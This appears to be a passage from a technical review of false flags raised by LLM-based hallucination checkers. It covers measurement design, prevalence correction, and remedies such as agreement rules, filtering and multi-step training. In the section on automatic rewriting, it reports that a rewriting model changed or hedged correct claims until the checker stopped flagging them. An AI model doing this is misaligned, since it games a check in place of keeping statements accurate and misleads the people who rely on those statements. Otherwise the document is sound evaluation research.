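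Using a model as the only labeller doesn't always favour it. GPT-5.4 wrote all the labels for Selvam and Ghosh, yet it had the lowest overall F1 of the three judges (82.5%, against 83.0% for Grok and 85.7% for Gemini). When labelling, it was told which fact had changed and only had to check whether the answer repeated it, but when judging, it had to look for any error without that information. It therefore had less chance to repeat its own mistakes.

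## How to measure false flags

A published precision figure depends on the texts, criterion and labels behind it, so it may not hold for someone else's documents. Anyone who relies on a checker can measure its false flags on their own texts with a few hundred human judgements:

1. Write down the criterion and the unit. The criterion has to settle whether true additions count as errors, how much a reader may infer, and which edition of the source applies. The unit can be a single claim or a whole answer.
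2. Draw one random sample from the flagged statements and another from the unflagged ones.
3. Shuffle the two samples together. At least two people then judge each statement against the full source, without seeing the checker's verdict.
4. Compare the judgements with the verdicts, and assign each false flag a cause.
5. Report the counts as well as the rates, and give the uncertainty of each rate.

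### Judging without seeing the verdict

People tend to agree with a verdict they have already seen. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tests whether items that language models recommend exist in a catalogue. Its labelling form showed annotators the judge model's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this biases them towards agreeing. Labels collected this way probably make a judge look more accurate than it is.

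*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) tested a model that selected Reddit posts for the study. Two annotators judged a mix of 50 posts that the model had kept and 50 that it had dropped, without knowing which were which. But the paper reports results only for the kept posts, of which one annotator approved 84% and the other 88%. These figures measure the model's precision and don't show how many suitable posts it dropped.

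Annotators who can't see the checker's verdict also miss errors, which is one source of the label faults described in the previous section. A third person who sees the checker's reasons can review every disagreement between the annotators and the checker. This review can only improve the checker's score, because it excludes statements that the annotators and the checker both got wrong, so it is best to report the rates from before and after the review.

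The same reader can assign the causes:

| Cause | What the reader finds |
|---|---|
| Wrong criterion | The statement is a true addition, and the criterion is factual correctness. |
| Missing evidence | The full source supports the statement, but the passages that the checker received do not. |
| Rewording | The checker accepts the statement once it uses the source's own words, as in the rewriting test. |
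| Missed deduction | The passages contain all the facts needed, but do not state the conclusion. |
| Invented error | The flag objects to a claim that the text does not make, or reports a contradiction that does not exist. |
| Faulty label | The flag was right and the annotators were wrong. |

The reader should look for missing evidence first, since a checker can't make a deduction from a sentence it never received.

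### A worked example

Many audits examine only the flags. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* describes the same habit in medicine, where doctors usually confirm a diagnosis only in people who have tested positive. Because the audit of 606 cardiology flags examined only flagged statements, it could measure precision but not the false positive rate.

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) describes a system that finds and repairs unsupported claims in answers based on retrieved documents. A program splits each suspect answer into claims. The model Qwen2.5 32B then estimates the probability that the source supports each claim, and the system flags any claim with a probability below 0.5. The study has labels for both flagged and unflagged claims.

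The researchers compared these flags with the human annotations in the RAGTruth dataset for 6,921 claims. The annotators had marked unsupported text in 1,206 of them. The system flagged 2,584 claims, and 1,035 of those flags were correct. That leaves 1,549 false flags, 171 unsupported claims that the system missed, and 4,166 claims that it correctly left unflagged.

| | Labelled unsupported | Not labelled unsupported | Total |
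|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,035 | 1,549 | 2,584 |
| Not flagged | 171 | 4,166 | 4,337 |
| Total | 1,206 | 5,715 | 6,921 |

The three rates are

$$\text{precision}=\frac{1035}{2584}=0.40,\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{1035}{1206}=0.86,\qquad \text{false positive rate}=\frac{1549}{5715}=0.27$$

Precision uses only the top row, so someone who had read just the flagged claims could calculate it. Calculating recall also requires the number of errors among the 4,337 unflagged claims. Recall would be 100% if there were none and 51% if there were 1,000. The false positive rate requires the number of correct claims that the system did not flag. That number is easier to estimate if the total is known and errors are rare, because nearly all the unflagged claims must then be correct.

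A sample of the unflagged claims is enough to estimate both rates. If people had judged only 200 flagged and 200 unflagged claims, they would probably have found about 80 real errors among the flagged claims and 8 among the unflagged ones. Eight in 200 is 4%, which suggests about 173 missed errors among the 4,337 unflagged claims, close to the actual 171.

With only eight errors in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for that 4% runs from about 2% to 8%. Recall could therefore be between about 76% and 92%, even before allowing for uncertainty in the flagged sample. The flagged sample gives a much more precise estimate of the false positive rate, between about 25% and 29%, and the uncertainty about missed errors barely changes that range.

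The unflagged sample matters most for a checker that seldom flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that a flag rate of zero puts no limit on the true error rate unless people check some of the text themselves.

### Why these figures may be too harsh

Some of the 1,549 apparent false flags may be correct. The annotators marked stretches of words in the original answers, while the program split the answers into claims by its own rules, so the researchers could match claims to annotations only approximately. A misplaced boundary can separate a claim from its mark. The researchers left out another 1,005 claims that they couldn't match at all.

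The annotators may have missed errors too. If a quarter of the apparent false flags were on real errors that the annotators had missed, precision would rise from 40% to 55%, and the false positive rate would fall from 27% to 22%. Three judge models found unsupported content in 74%, 78% and 98% of the suspect answers that the annotators had marked as clean. Mulakkayala and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether the annotators missed a great deal or the judges flag too much. The model that raised the flags dates from 2024 and ran in a compressed form, so its rates are weak evidence of how the best checkers of late 2026 perform.

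The false-flag rate also depends on whether it is measured per claim or per answer. The system flagged 27% of correct claims, but it edited 83.5% of the answers that annotators had marked as clean. An answer contained almost nine claims on average, and one false flag was enough to change it.

### Precision when errors are rare

In this test, 17% of the claims were labelled unsupported. This share is high because another detector had already selected the answers as suspect. Annotators had found unsupported text in 81% of the selected answers, compared with 35% of answers in the full test set.

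Precision falls when errors are rare, as in the earlier example of fabricated references. If $\pi$ is the share of claims that are wrong, $R$ is recall and $F$ is the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{R\pi}{R\pi+F(1-\pi)}$$

To find the proportion of flags that are correct, divide the share of all claims that receive a correct flag by the share that receive any flag. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives this formula for medical tests.

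Suppose the same checker reads 10,000 claims of which 2% are wrong, and its recall and false positive rate stay the same. It flags about 172 of the 200 wrong claims and 2,656 of the 9,800 correct ones. Only 172 of its 2,828 flags are right, a precision of about 6%.

| Share of claims that are wrong | Precision |
|---|---|
| 17.4%, as in the study | 40% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 2% | 6% |
| 1% | 3% |

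For half of the flags to be right when 2% of the claims are wrong, the false positive rate would have to fall from 27% to below 2%, with no loss of recall.

Recall and the false positive rate may vary with the text being checked. Careful writing probably contains subtler errors, which are harder to catch. The checker's typical probability of support was 0.97 for claims in summaries but 0.56 for claims in answers to questions, so a fixed cut-off of 0.5 would probably flag a much larger share of the claims in answers.

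### Correcting a flag rate

People sometimes use a checker to estimate how much of a text is wrong, rather than to find particular errors. The share of claims flagged is a poor estimate because it includes false flags and leaves out missed errors. In the 2% example, the checker flags 28% of the claims.

Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, solved the same problem for diseases. Every flag falls on either a wrong claim or a correct one, so the share of claims flagged, $p$, is

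$$p=R\pi+F(1-\pi)=F+(R-F)\pi$$

Subtracting $F$ and dividing by $R-F$ gives the true share of wrong claims:

$$\pi=\frac{p-F}{R-F}$$

In the worked example, $p$ is 2,584/6,921, or 0.373, and the formula gives

$$\pi=\frac{0.373-0.271}{0.858-0.271}=0.174$$

This must match the labelled share, 1,206/6,921, because $R$ and $F$ come from the same claims. The formula is useful for new, unlabelled text. If the checker flagged 30% of the claims in a new batch, the estimated share of wrong claims would be 4.9%.

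If the checker flagged 25%, the estimate would be −3.6%, which is impossible. A checker with a false positive rate of 27% and a higher recall should flag at least 27% of any large text. An impossible result means the rates don't fit the new text or the samples were too small.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a formula for the uncertainty. Suppose the new batch has $n$ claims, and people have labelled $m_1$ wrong and $m_0$ correct claims to measure $R$ and $F$. The variance of the estimate is then about

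$$\frac{1}{(R-F)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{\pi^2R(1-R)}{m_1}+\frac{(1-\pi)^2F(1-F)}{m_0}\right]$$

When the error rate $\pi$ is low, $\pi^2$ is close to 0 and $(1-\pi)^2$ is close to 1, so uncertainty about the false positive rate matters far more than uncertainty about recall. Suppose 2% of the claims in a new batch of 10,000 are wrong. If people have labelled 100 wrong and 100 correct claims, the estimate is 2% plus or minus 15 points. With all 6,921 labelled claims from the study, it is 2% plus or minus 2.4 points, which still doesn't rule out a batch with no errors.

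Even that is optimistic, because the formula treats claims as independent, but many of these claims come from the same answers. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that intervals calculated by Rogan and Gladen's original method are known to perform poorly.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) adjust the confidence interval for small samples and suggest how to divide the labelling work. People first label about ten correct and ten incorrect statements, then put the remaining effort into whichever kind adds more uncertainty, usually the correct statements if the text has few errors.

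In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, people had found only three recommended items that weren't in the film catalogue. With so few labels, three of the four corrected rates came out below zero, and the paper kept the uncorrected rates as its main result.

### Error rates that do not carry over

The correction also assumes that the checker makes mistakes at the same rates on the new text. In the 2% example, if the false positive rate on the new text were 32% instead of 27%, the corrected estimate would be 10%, five times the true figure.

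Dividing by $R-F$ magnifies the error from such mismatches, especially when the checker is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured $R-F$, known as Youden's $J$, for models that graded answers to exam questions. $J$ is 0 for a judge that can't tell right from wrong and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. When Fiedler used the judge's rates on one model's answers to correct both models' scores, the less accurate model came out ahead with high confidence in one biology comparison.

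PPI++, an alternative, starts from the error rate people found in a labelled sample and adjusts it according to how much more or less often the checker flags the rest of the text than the sample. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ was more stable with weak judges, but it needs labelled answers from every model in the comparison.

### Similar accuracy, different errors

*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025, Findings of the ACL) re-evaluated five checkers on 11 datasets of claims and source documents. A public leaderboard ranks such checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of real errors flagged and the share of correct statements accepted, or $(R+1-F)/2$ in the notation above. Two checkers with the same balanced accuracy can flag very different shares of correct statements.

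| Dataset | Checker | Balanced accuracy | Real errors flagged | Correct statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TofuEval, media interviews | GPT-4 Turbo | 68.5% | 40.7% | 3.7% |
| TofuEval, media interviews | MiniCheck RoBERTa | 68.8% | 62.7% | 25.1% |
| ExpertQA | GPT-4 Turbo | 60.8% | 53.1% | 31.5% |
| ExpertQA | MiniCheck 7B | 60.0% | 66.8% | 46.8% |

Six models wrote the media interview summaries. According to the human labels, between 18.6% and 20.4% of each model's statements were unsupported. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 6.3% to 12.7% of statements and MiniCheck RoBERTa flagged 29.7% to 35.6%, so GPT-4 Turbo underestimated every model's error rate and MiniCheck RoBERTa overestimated it. For a true error rate of 20%, the flag rate formula gives 11% for GPT-4 Turbo and 33% for MiniCheck RoBERTa, both within the observed ranges.

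Labeling errors may account for some of GPT-4 Turbo's shortfall. The audit by Seo and colleagues found that several statements about these interviews labeled "unsupported" were supported, so the true error rates may be lower than those calculated from the labels.

The gaps between the flagged and labelled error rates grew when Godbole and Jia counted a summary as wrong if any statement in it was wrong. In one model's summaries, GPT-4 Turbo flagged 6.3% of the statements, while 19.2% were labelled unsupported. It flagged 19.2% of the summaries, while 49.0% contained a statement labelled unsupported.

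Even within one dataset, a checker can overestimate the share of unsupported statements for one system and underestimate it for another, so a single correction can't fix both estimates. ExpertQA includes answers from several systems based on GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 62.1% of one system's statements when 27.4% were labelled unsupported, and 9.8% of another's when 20.3% were.

Godbole and Jia tested the Rogan and Gladen correction, which they call "adjusted counts", on RAGTruth. They measured MiniCheck 7B's error rates on answers from one model, then used them to correct its estimates of five other models' error rates. The table shows the average gap between the estimated and labelled error rates, in percentage points.

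| Texts | No correction | Corrected, average over all six models | Corrected with rates measured on GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 65.6 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 11.2 |
| Answers to search questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 22.9 |
| Descriptions of businesses | 15.4 | 26.9 | 52.8 |

On average, the correction helped with only one of the four kinds of text. GPT-3.5 Turbo was an especially bad choice for measuring the rates. Only 0.8% of its statements in the CNN and Daily Mail summaries were errors, so there was little evidence about the checker's recall. For those summaries, the correction did help when the rates came from any of the four models with error rates of 4.8% or more. But for the descriptions of businesses, it slightly worsened the estimates even with rates from Mistral 7B, which had an error rate of 21.7%. A good calibration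 sample needs to contain enough errors and resemble the text the checker will be used on.

A good estimate of the overall error rate doesn't make the individual flags reliable. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge made 8 false positives and missed 16 errors. These 24 mistakes partly cancelled out, so its estimate of the overall error rate was off by only 4 points.

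### Two checkers on the same claims

Running a second checker is cheaper than hiring annotators, but it can't replace them. In September 2026, Goyal and colleagues published an audit of Reddit Answers, a search feature that writes answers from users' comments. As part of the audit, they tested whether the comments supported each of 2,000 claims from these answers.

MiniCheck 7B found no support for 28.8% of the claims, and GPT-4o-mini found none for 11.0%. Each checker compared each claim with the comments the answer quoted, other comments it listed as sources, and similar comments from the same discussions. Both flagged 8.7% of the claims, and at least one flagged 31.1%. Agreement between the checkers was moderate for the quoted comments (kappa 0.42) but close to chance for comments the answer had not used (kappa 0.09).

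Goyal and colleagues conclude that these figures can't establish the true rate, although they treat the 8.7% as a conservative sign that some claims lack support. The true rate could be below 8.7%, because both checkers may reject the same correct paraphrase, or above 31.1%, because both may miss the same error. Both checkers flagged claims about finance most often, at 37.5% and 13.5%. That could mean that those answers are less reliable, or just that financial claims are harder for both checkers to assess.

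To estimate the true rate, people would have to judge a sample of claims from each of four groups. Both checkers flagged about 174 claims, MiniCheck alone flagged 402, GPT-4o-mini alone flagged 46, and neither flagged 1,378. The unflagged group has to be included because if 5% of its claims were unsupported, both checkers would have missed about 69 errors.

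## How to reduce false flags, and what it costs

A checker that flags nothing has no false flags, so a remedy must be judged by comparing the false flags it removes with the real errors it lets through. Some checkers estimate the probability that the source supports a claim and flag the claim if that probability is below a cut-off. The easiest remedy, which serves as a baseline, is for users to lower the cut-off. Mulakkayala and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5 in the system from the previous section's worked example, but they also report results for other cut-offs on the same 6,921 claims.

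| Flag if the probability of support is below | False flags | Correct flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2,217 | 1,098 | 33% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 1,549 | 1,035 | 40% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 1,098 | 952 | 46% | 79% |

Going from 0.5 to 0.1 removes 451 false flags and 83 correct ones, or 5.4 false flags for each correct one. More than half of the remaining flags are false. The ratio of false to correct flags removed allows only a rough comparison with other remedies, because false flags are easier to remove where there are many of them.

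### A third verdict and a second search

A checker that can only answer "supported" or "unsupported" has to flag a true claim whenever the search misses the right passage. With a third verdict for claims the evidence doesn't mention, the checker immediately flags only the claims that the evidence contradicts. For each unmentioned claim, the program searches again for the missing fact and the checker judges the claim again. If that search also fails, the user sees "no evidence found" instead of "false".

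The third verdict does harm if users ignore it. *When Citations Mislead?* tested seven models on 3,396 claims about decisions of New York's highest court. The decisions support a quarter of the claims, contradict half and don't mention the rest. The models read the full decisions and gave one of three verdicts on each claim.

| Claims that the decision | Judged "refuted" | Judged "not found" | Judged "supported" |
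|---|---|---|---|
| doesn't mention | 5.4% | 79.2% | 15.4% |
| contradicts | 94.3% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| supports | 2.0% | 0.2% | 97.8% |

When "refuted" and "not found" both counted as flags, the models caught 92% of the bad claims and flagged 2.2% of the good ones. When only "refuted" counted, they caught 65% and flagged 2.0%. Ignoring "not found" would miss another 27% of the bad claims and prevent almost no false flags. The models had the complete source, so "not found" nearly always meant the claim wasn't there. A separate "not found" verdict is worth having when the evidence may be incomplete.

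Letting a checker answer "unverifiable" does not stop it from reporting contradictions that don't exist. The checker in the cardiology audit by Masimov and colleagues had that option, yet nearly half of its "refuted" verdicts were on claims that the guidelines did not contradict.

The evidence that a second search helps is weak. Pavlíček and colleagues compared a single search with several procedures that let the model decide whether to search again. On small collections built from the annotators' own evidence, one search found all the evidence needed for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The longer procedures used two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain. On the full collections, which included about 20 million Wikipedia passages, accuracy with a single search was 17 to 29 points lower, and none of the longer procedures made up the difference.

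One of those procedures closely resembles the remedy described here. It prompts the model to judge whether the passages are enough and, if they aren't, to identify the missing fact. In a repeat run with less random variation, it improved results by one to four points. All of these tests used one 9-billion-parameter model, and a stronger model might write better queries. Still, improving the first retrieval looks like a safer choice than searching repeatedly.

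### Worked examples in the prompt

Seo and colleagues gave 12 general models a prompt with nine examples, three for each of the labels "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory". Each example included the reasoning behind its label. On the corrected benchmark, macro F1 rose for nearly every model: from 85.4 to 88.7 for o1, from 83.3 to 87.3 for GPT-4o, and from 67.2 to 73.9 for the small Llama 3.1 8B. The choice of examples made little difference for GPT-4o, which scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with four other sets.

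The gains were uneven, however. The o1 model gained 5.5 points on the 11 AggreFact datasets but lost 3.4 on CoverBench, which contains financial tables and other unusual formats.

F1 can rise even if false flags don't fall. The prompt with examples was also the strict prompt, under which models accepted fewer ambiguous statements, so much of the gain may have come from catching more errors. *ETRACER* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports precision and recall separately. Models had to find the source sentences that contradict each sentence of an answer. Adding seven examples raised GPT-4o's recall from 49% to 65% but lowered its precision from 91% to 87%. Recall also rose and precision fell for the open model Qwen3-235B.

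In the FINAL benchmark, the effect of adding examples to the plain prompt depended on the model. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found that GPT-4o's precision fell from 70% to 59% and its recall rose from 35% to 56%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's precision rose from 46% to 66% and its recall fell from 49% to 39%. Examples seem to change how readily a model flags statements as well as how well it judges them. Measuring the false positive rate before and after adding examples would show whether they reduce false flags. It probably helps to include examples of correct statements that look wrong, such as a total that the source never states.

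### Training small checkers on multi-step inference

Small checkers often flag a correct claim because they fail to combine facts. To train a checker to do this, Seo and colleagues had a language model write claims that need several documents to verify. The model takes a fact from one Wikipedia article, asks a question about it and answers the question from another article. For instance, it starts with "computers can execute programs" and asks what a computer program is. After several such steps, it writes a statement that rests on all the facts collected. It creates unsupported statements by removing some of the supporting documents or changing a detail.

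Training Llama 3.1 8B on 25,200 of these examples plus 57,000 from ANLI, an existing entailment dataset, gave a macro F1 of 83.8. Training it on ANLI alone gave 81.1. The gains were largest on the two groups that need complex reasoning, CoverBench (7.5 points) and Hover (5.4 points).

The study doesn't report false positive rates, but its other figures imply them. Let $A$ be the number of supported statements that the checker accepts, $N$ the number of unsupported statements that it flags, and $E$ the number of wrong verdicts of either kind. The two F1 scores are then

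$$F_{\text{supported}}=\frac{2A}{2A+E},\qquad F_{\text{unsupported}}=\frac{2N}{2N+E}$$

The corrected benchmark has 897 supported and 693 unsupported statements, so $A+N+E=1590$, and the three equations give all three numbers.

| Form of the reply | Correct statements flagged: ANLI only → with multi-step data | Errors missed: ANLI only → with multi-step data |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, then verdict | 19% → 15% | 17% → 17% |
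| Verdict only | 18% → 16% | 20% → 16% |

In both forms, false flags fell with no meaningful loss of recall. The other remedies with figures in this section mostly reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other, whereas this one makes the checker better at its task. But it requires training a model, and the trained model still flagged about one correct statement in six.

### Filtering out texts that look error-free

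In the FINAL experiments, a filter first checked whether each summary was consistent with its document, and only the summaries that failed went on to a model that listed their errors. The filter was either that same model or TrueTeacher, an older specialised model with 11 billion parameters. Peisakhovsky and colleagues also simulated a perfect filter with the gold labels. The table averages the results of the four models.

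| First pass | Precision | Recall | False flags per 100 real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 57% | 32 |
| Same model | 76% | 42% | 13 |
| TrueTeacher | 71% | 52% | 22 |
| Perfect filter | 72% | 57% | 22 |

When each model filtered its own flags, precision rose by 12 points and recall fell by 14. For every 100 real errors, filtering removed 19 false flags and 14 correct ones, or 1.3 false flags for each correct one. TrueTeacher did better, removing about 2.2 false flags for each correct one.

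A perfect filter would still leave two-thirds of the false flags, because those flags fall on summaries that do contain an error somewhere. Filtering by the same model reached higher precision than the perfect filter, but only by also discarding summaries with real errors. Filtering should work better on ordinary text, because only a fifth of the summaries in FINAL are error-free and a filter can prevent more false flags when more of the texts are error-free.

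### Requiring two checkers to agree

The cardiology study allows two tests of agreement. The first uses the flags its checker raised under the four search designs. The next table shows the effect of requiring a claim to be flagged under several of them.

| Designs that must flag the claim | Claims flagged | Real errors | Precision | Share of the 59 known errors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 160 | 59 | 37% | 100% |
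| At least two | 110 | 46 | 42% | 78% |
| At least three | 75 | 38 | 51% | 64% |
| All four | 55 | 31 | 56% | 53% |

Precision rises with every extra design, but requiring all four would discard nearly half of the known errors.

Requiring the same checker to repeat a flag would be worse. For each design, only about 12% of the real errors it caught at least once in three runs were flagged in all three.

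A second judge did better. Masimov and colleagues gave all 606 flags from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5.4, a stronger model, with the same passages and prompt.

| Audit result | Flags | GPT-5.4 also refuted the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Real error | 284 | 234 |
| Verifier error | 235 | 113 |
| Correct by another source | 50 | 21 |
| Version mismatch | 37 | 15 |
| Total | 606 | 383 |

Requiring both models to agree on a flag would raise precision from 284/606 (47%) to 234/383 (61%). The rule would keep 82% of the real errors found and remove 3.5 other flags for each real error lost. It is also cheap, because the expensive model checks only the claims that the cheap one has flagged.

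The 82% is a share of the errors that the first model had already caught. An internist who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts found five wrong. From this, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, or about 452, with a plausible range of 95 to 963. On that estimate, the first model caught roughly 39% of all errors, and requiring agreement would reduce this to 32%.

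GPT-5.4 also upheld almost half of the verifier errors. The two models come from the same company and saw the same five passages, so a misleading passage could mislead both.

Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, paired two very different systems. Jev is a small commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability but no text, and GPT-6 Astra is a large general model that cost 187 times as much per claim. Both judged 495 claims from the AggreFact datasets, of which annotators had marked 198 unsupported. The published counts give these rates:

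| Flagged by | Flags | Correct flags | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 206 | 152 | 74% | 77% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 249 | 170 | 68% | 86% | 27% |
| Both | 190 | 148 | 78% | 75% | 14% |

Keeping only the GPT-6 Astra flags that Jev agrees with removes 37 false flags and 22 correct ones, a much worse ratio than in the cardiology study. In the table, a strong model from 2026 can still flag a quarter of the statements labelled correct. Some of those flags are probably right, because Seo and colleagues found many wrong labels in these datasets.

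The two systems can also work as a cascade, in which Jev decides the claims it is confident about and sends the rest to GPT-6 Astra. With 30% of claims sent on, the cost per thousand claims fell from $8.93 to $2.92. Balanced accuracy was 74%, about the same as for GPT-6 Astra alone, but the cascade accepted 19% of the unsupported claims instead of 14%. Sending on a similar share at random saved as much money with no clear loss of accuracy, so the main benefit of a cascade is the lower cost. Atef and do Rosario work for a company that sells claim verification, a conflict of interest that they disclose.

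### Quoted evidence for every flag

A developer can require the checker to quote, with each flag, the wrong words in the text and the words in the source that contradict them. Ordinary code then drops the flag if either quote doesn't match the document it came from. This should stop flags that rest on an invented passage, and most flags on omissions, because an omission leaves no wrong words to quote. Flags on unsupported details need an exemption, since the source has no passage contradicting those details.

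Direct tests of this rule are hard to find, but related results suggest it has limits. *VERGE* (2026) describes a system that finds symptoms of early-onset colorectal cancer in clinical notes and cites the text behind each finding. Its checker sent 367 of 4,033 claims back for correction. In those claims, the system cited real text for the wrong claim much more often than it made up evidence. A program that only checks that a quotation exists would miss the more common fault.

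Strict evidence rules can also discard good verdicts. In the checker that Pavlíček and colleagues built, these rules changed 18 definite verdicts to "not enough information" even though the checker had the complete evidence. They lowered accuracy on real-world claims by six points.

Quotations may be most useful to the people who read the flags. Chu and colleagues asked 30 people whether sentences from an answer could be cited as they stood. Some sentences had both supporting and contradicting evidence and should have been rejected. Participants rejected them 28% of the time with only the full sources, 23% when the supporting sentences were highlighted, and 52% when the contradicting ones were highlighted too. The difference between 28% and 23% could be due to chance. Human annotators chose the highlights, so the study tested how people use correct evidence, not how well they spot a false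 flag.

### Why flags should not trigger automatic rewriting

A false flag wastes a reader's time, and if the system rewrites flagged claims automatically, it can also turn a correct statement into a false one. In the cardiology system, GPT-5.4 rewrote every refuted claim and GPT-4.1-mini checked the new answer, for up to three rounds. The table shows how the distinct claims ended up.

| Outcome | Real errors (59) | Correct claims flagged by mistake (75) |
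|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened to a safer claim | 8 | 17 |
| Made wrong by the rewrite | 4 | 15 |
| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still flagged at the end | 6 | 8 |
| Different results in different runs | 2 | 5 |

The rewriting model turned one in five wrongly flagged claims into errors. It was told to fix a claim that was already correct, so it changed a correct detail or hedged until the checker stopped flagging the claim.

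Rewriting still did more good than harm. The first check raised 284 flags on real errors, while the claims still flagged in the final answers included 49 real errors. Correction had introduced 17 of those 49 (35%). The count excludes errors that the checker accepted, so it understates how many remained. Masimov and colleagues found that the second judge would not have raised 20 of the 44 flags that led to harmful corrections. Having the second judge check each flag before rewriting would therefore have prevented some of the damage.

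*RagHarnessDebugger* (2026) tested a veto on automatic revisions in a system that draws inferences from contracts. Without the veto, the revisions would have made 46 right answers wrong and 40 wrong answers right, which is slightly worse than doing nothing. The veto stopped 40 of the 46 harmful changes but also 25 of the 40 useful ones, leaving 15 repairs and 6 new errors. On a second set of contracts, the veto reduced new errors from 35 to 7 and repairs from 34 to 14.

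Repairing flagged text can also damage it without adding a false statement. Mulakkayala and colleagues tried deleting each flagged claim, replacing it with text from the source, or rewriting it. Deletion removed over a third of the text on average, although most of the flags were false according to the human labels. In one replacement, a description of a restaurant's ambiance as "classy and casual" was replaced with a complaint that its menu was "too scattered and overwhelming". The complaint was in the source but had nothing to do with the ambiance.

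Automatic checking did better in a small test of 64 cases in *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), where it reduced the number of errors by 10 and turned no correct answer into a wrong one. With so few cases, the true rate of such harm could still be as high as 4.6%. In a related test, the model corrected its claim in all 33 cases where the evidence contradicted it, and did no harm in 33 cases where the evidence supported it. Rewriting seems fairly safe when the evidence is right, and the danger in the cardiology system came mostly from wrong verdicts.

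The safer default is to show a person the flag, the evidence and the original sentence. If nobody can review every flag, a system can apply only the corrections that a second checker confirms, and keep the original text so that someone can undo a wrong correction.

### When missed errors matter more

Reducing false flags is not always the right goal. In the legal benchmark, the models' main weakness was accepting unsupported claims. They accepted 15.4% of the claims that the decision didn't mention, but flagged only 2.2% of the supported ones. Llama 3.3 70B accepted almost half of the unmentioned claims, and Gemini 3 Flash fewer than 4%. The models had the most trouble with claims that cited a plausible precedent that appeared nowhere in the decision. A lawyer who trusts such a claim may put a baseless citation before a court, which is much worse than checking a good one twice. Filters and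 agreement rules would let more unsupported claims through.

The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. A language model wrote the supported claims directly from the decisions, which makes them easier to confirm than claims in real briefs. Some of the claims classed as absent may also be supported. One describes an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision cites only the section of the traffic law that covers this offence, but a reader with legal knowledge could infer the description.

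Even these low rates produce many false flags when errors are rare. If 5% of the claims in a brief had no basis in the cited decision and the rest were supported, about a third of the flags would be false, and the checker would still miss 15% of the baseless claims. A lawyer would probably accept the extra checks, but a casual reader might start to ignore the checker altogether.

The right remedy also depends on what caused the false flags, which the audit described in the previous section can establish.

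| Cause of the false flags | Remedy | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| True additions judged by the wrong criterion | State the criterion in the prompt | Weak checkers miss many more errors |
| Missing or shortened evidence | Better retrieval, full passages and a "not stated" verdict | Invented details pass if users ignore that verdict |
| Outdated evidence or recent events | Give the checker the right edition and date, and allow "uncertain" | More claims are left for people to check |
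| Harmless rewording or rounding | A second checker, and a written rule for numbers | The second checker also rejects some correct flags |
| Missed deductions | Training on multi-step inference, or worked examples | Training takes effort, and examples can increase false flags |
| Omissions reported as errors | Require the wrong words from the text, and check for omissions separately | An extra check |
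| Invented errors | Quotations that a program verifies, then a second judge | Real quotations can still be irrelevant |
| Many error-free texts | A first pass that filters them out | Recall fell by 14 points in FINAL when models filtered their own work |
| Faulty human labels | Correct the labels and leave the checker alone | Several minutes of human work per statement |
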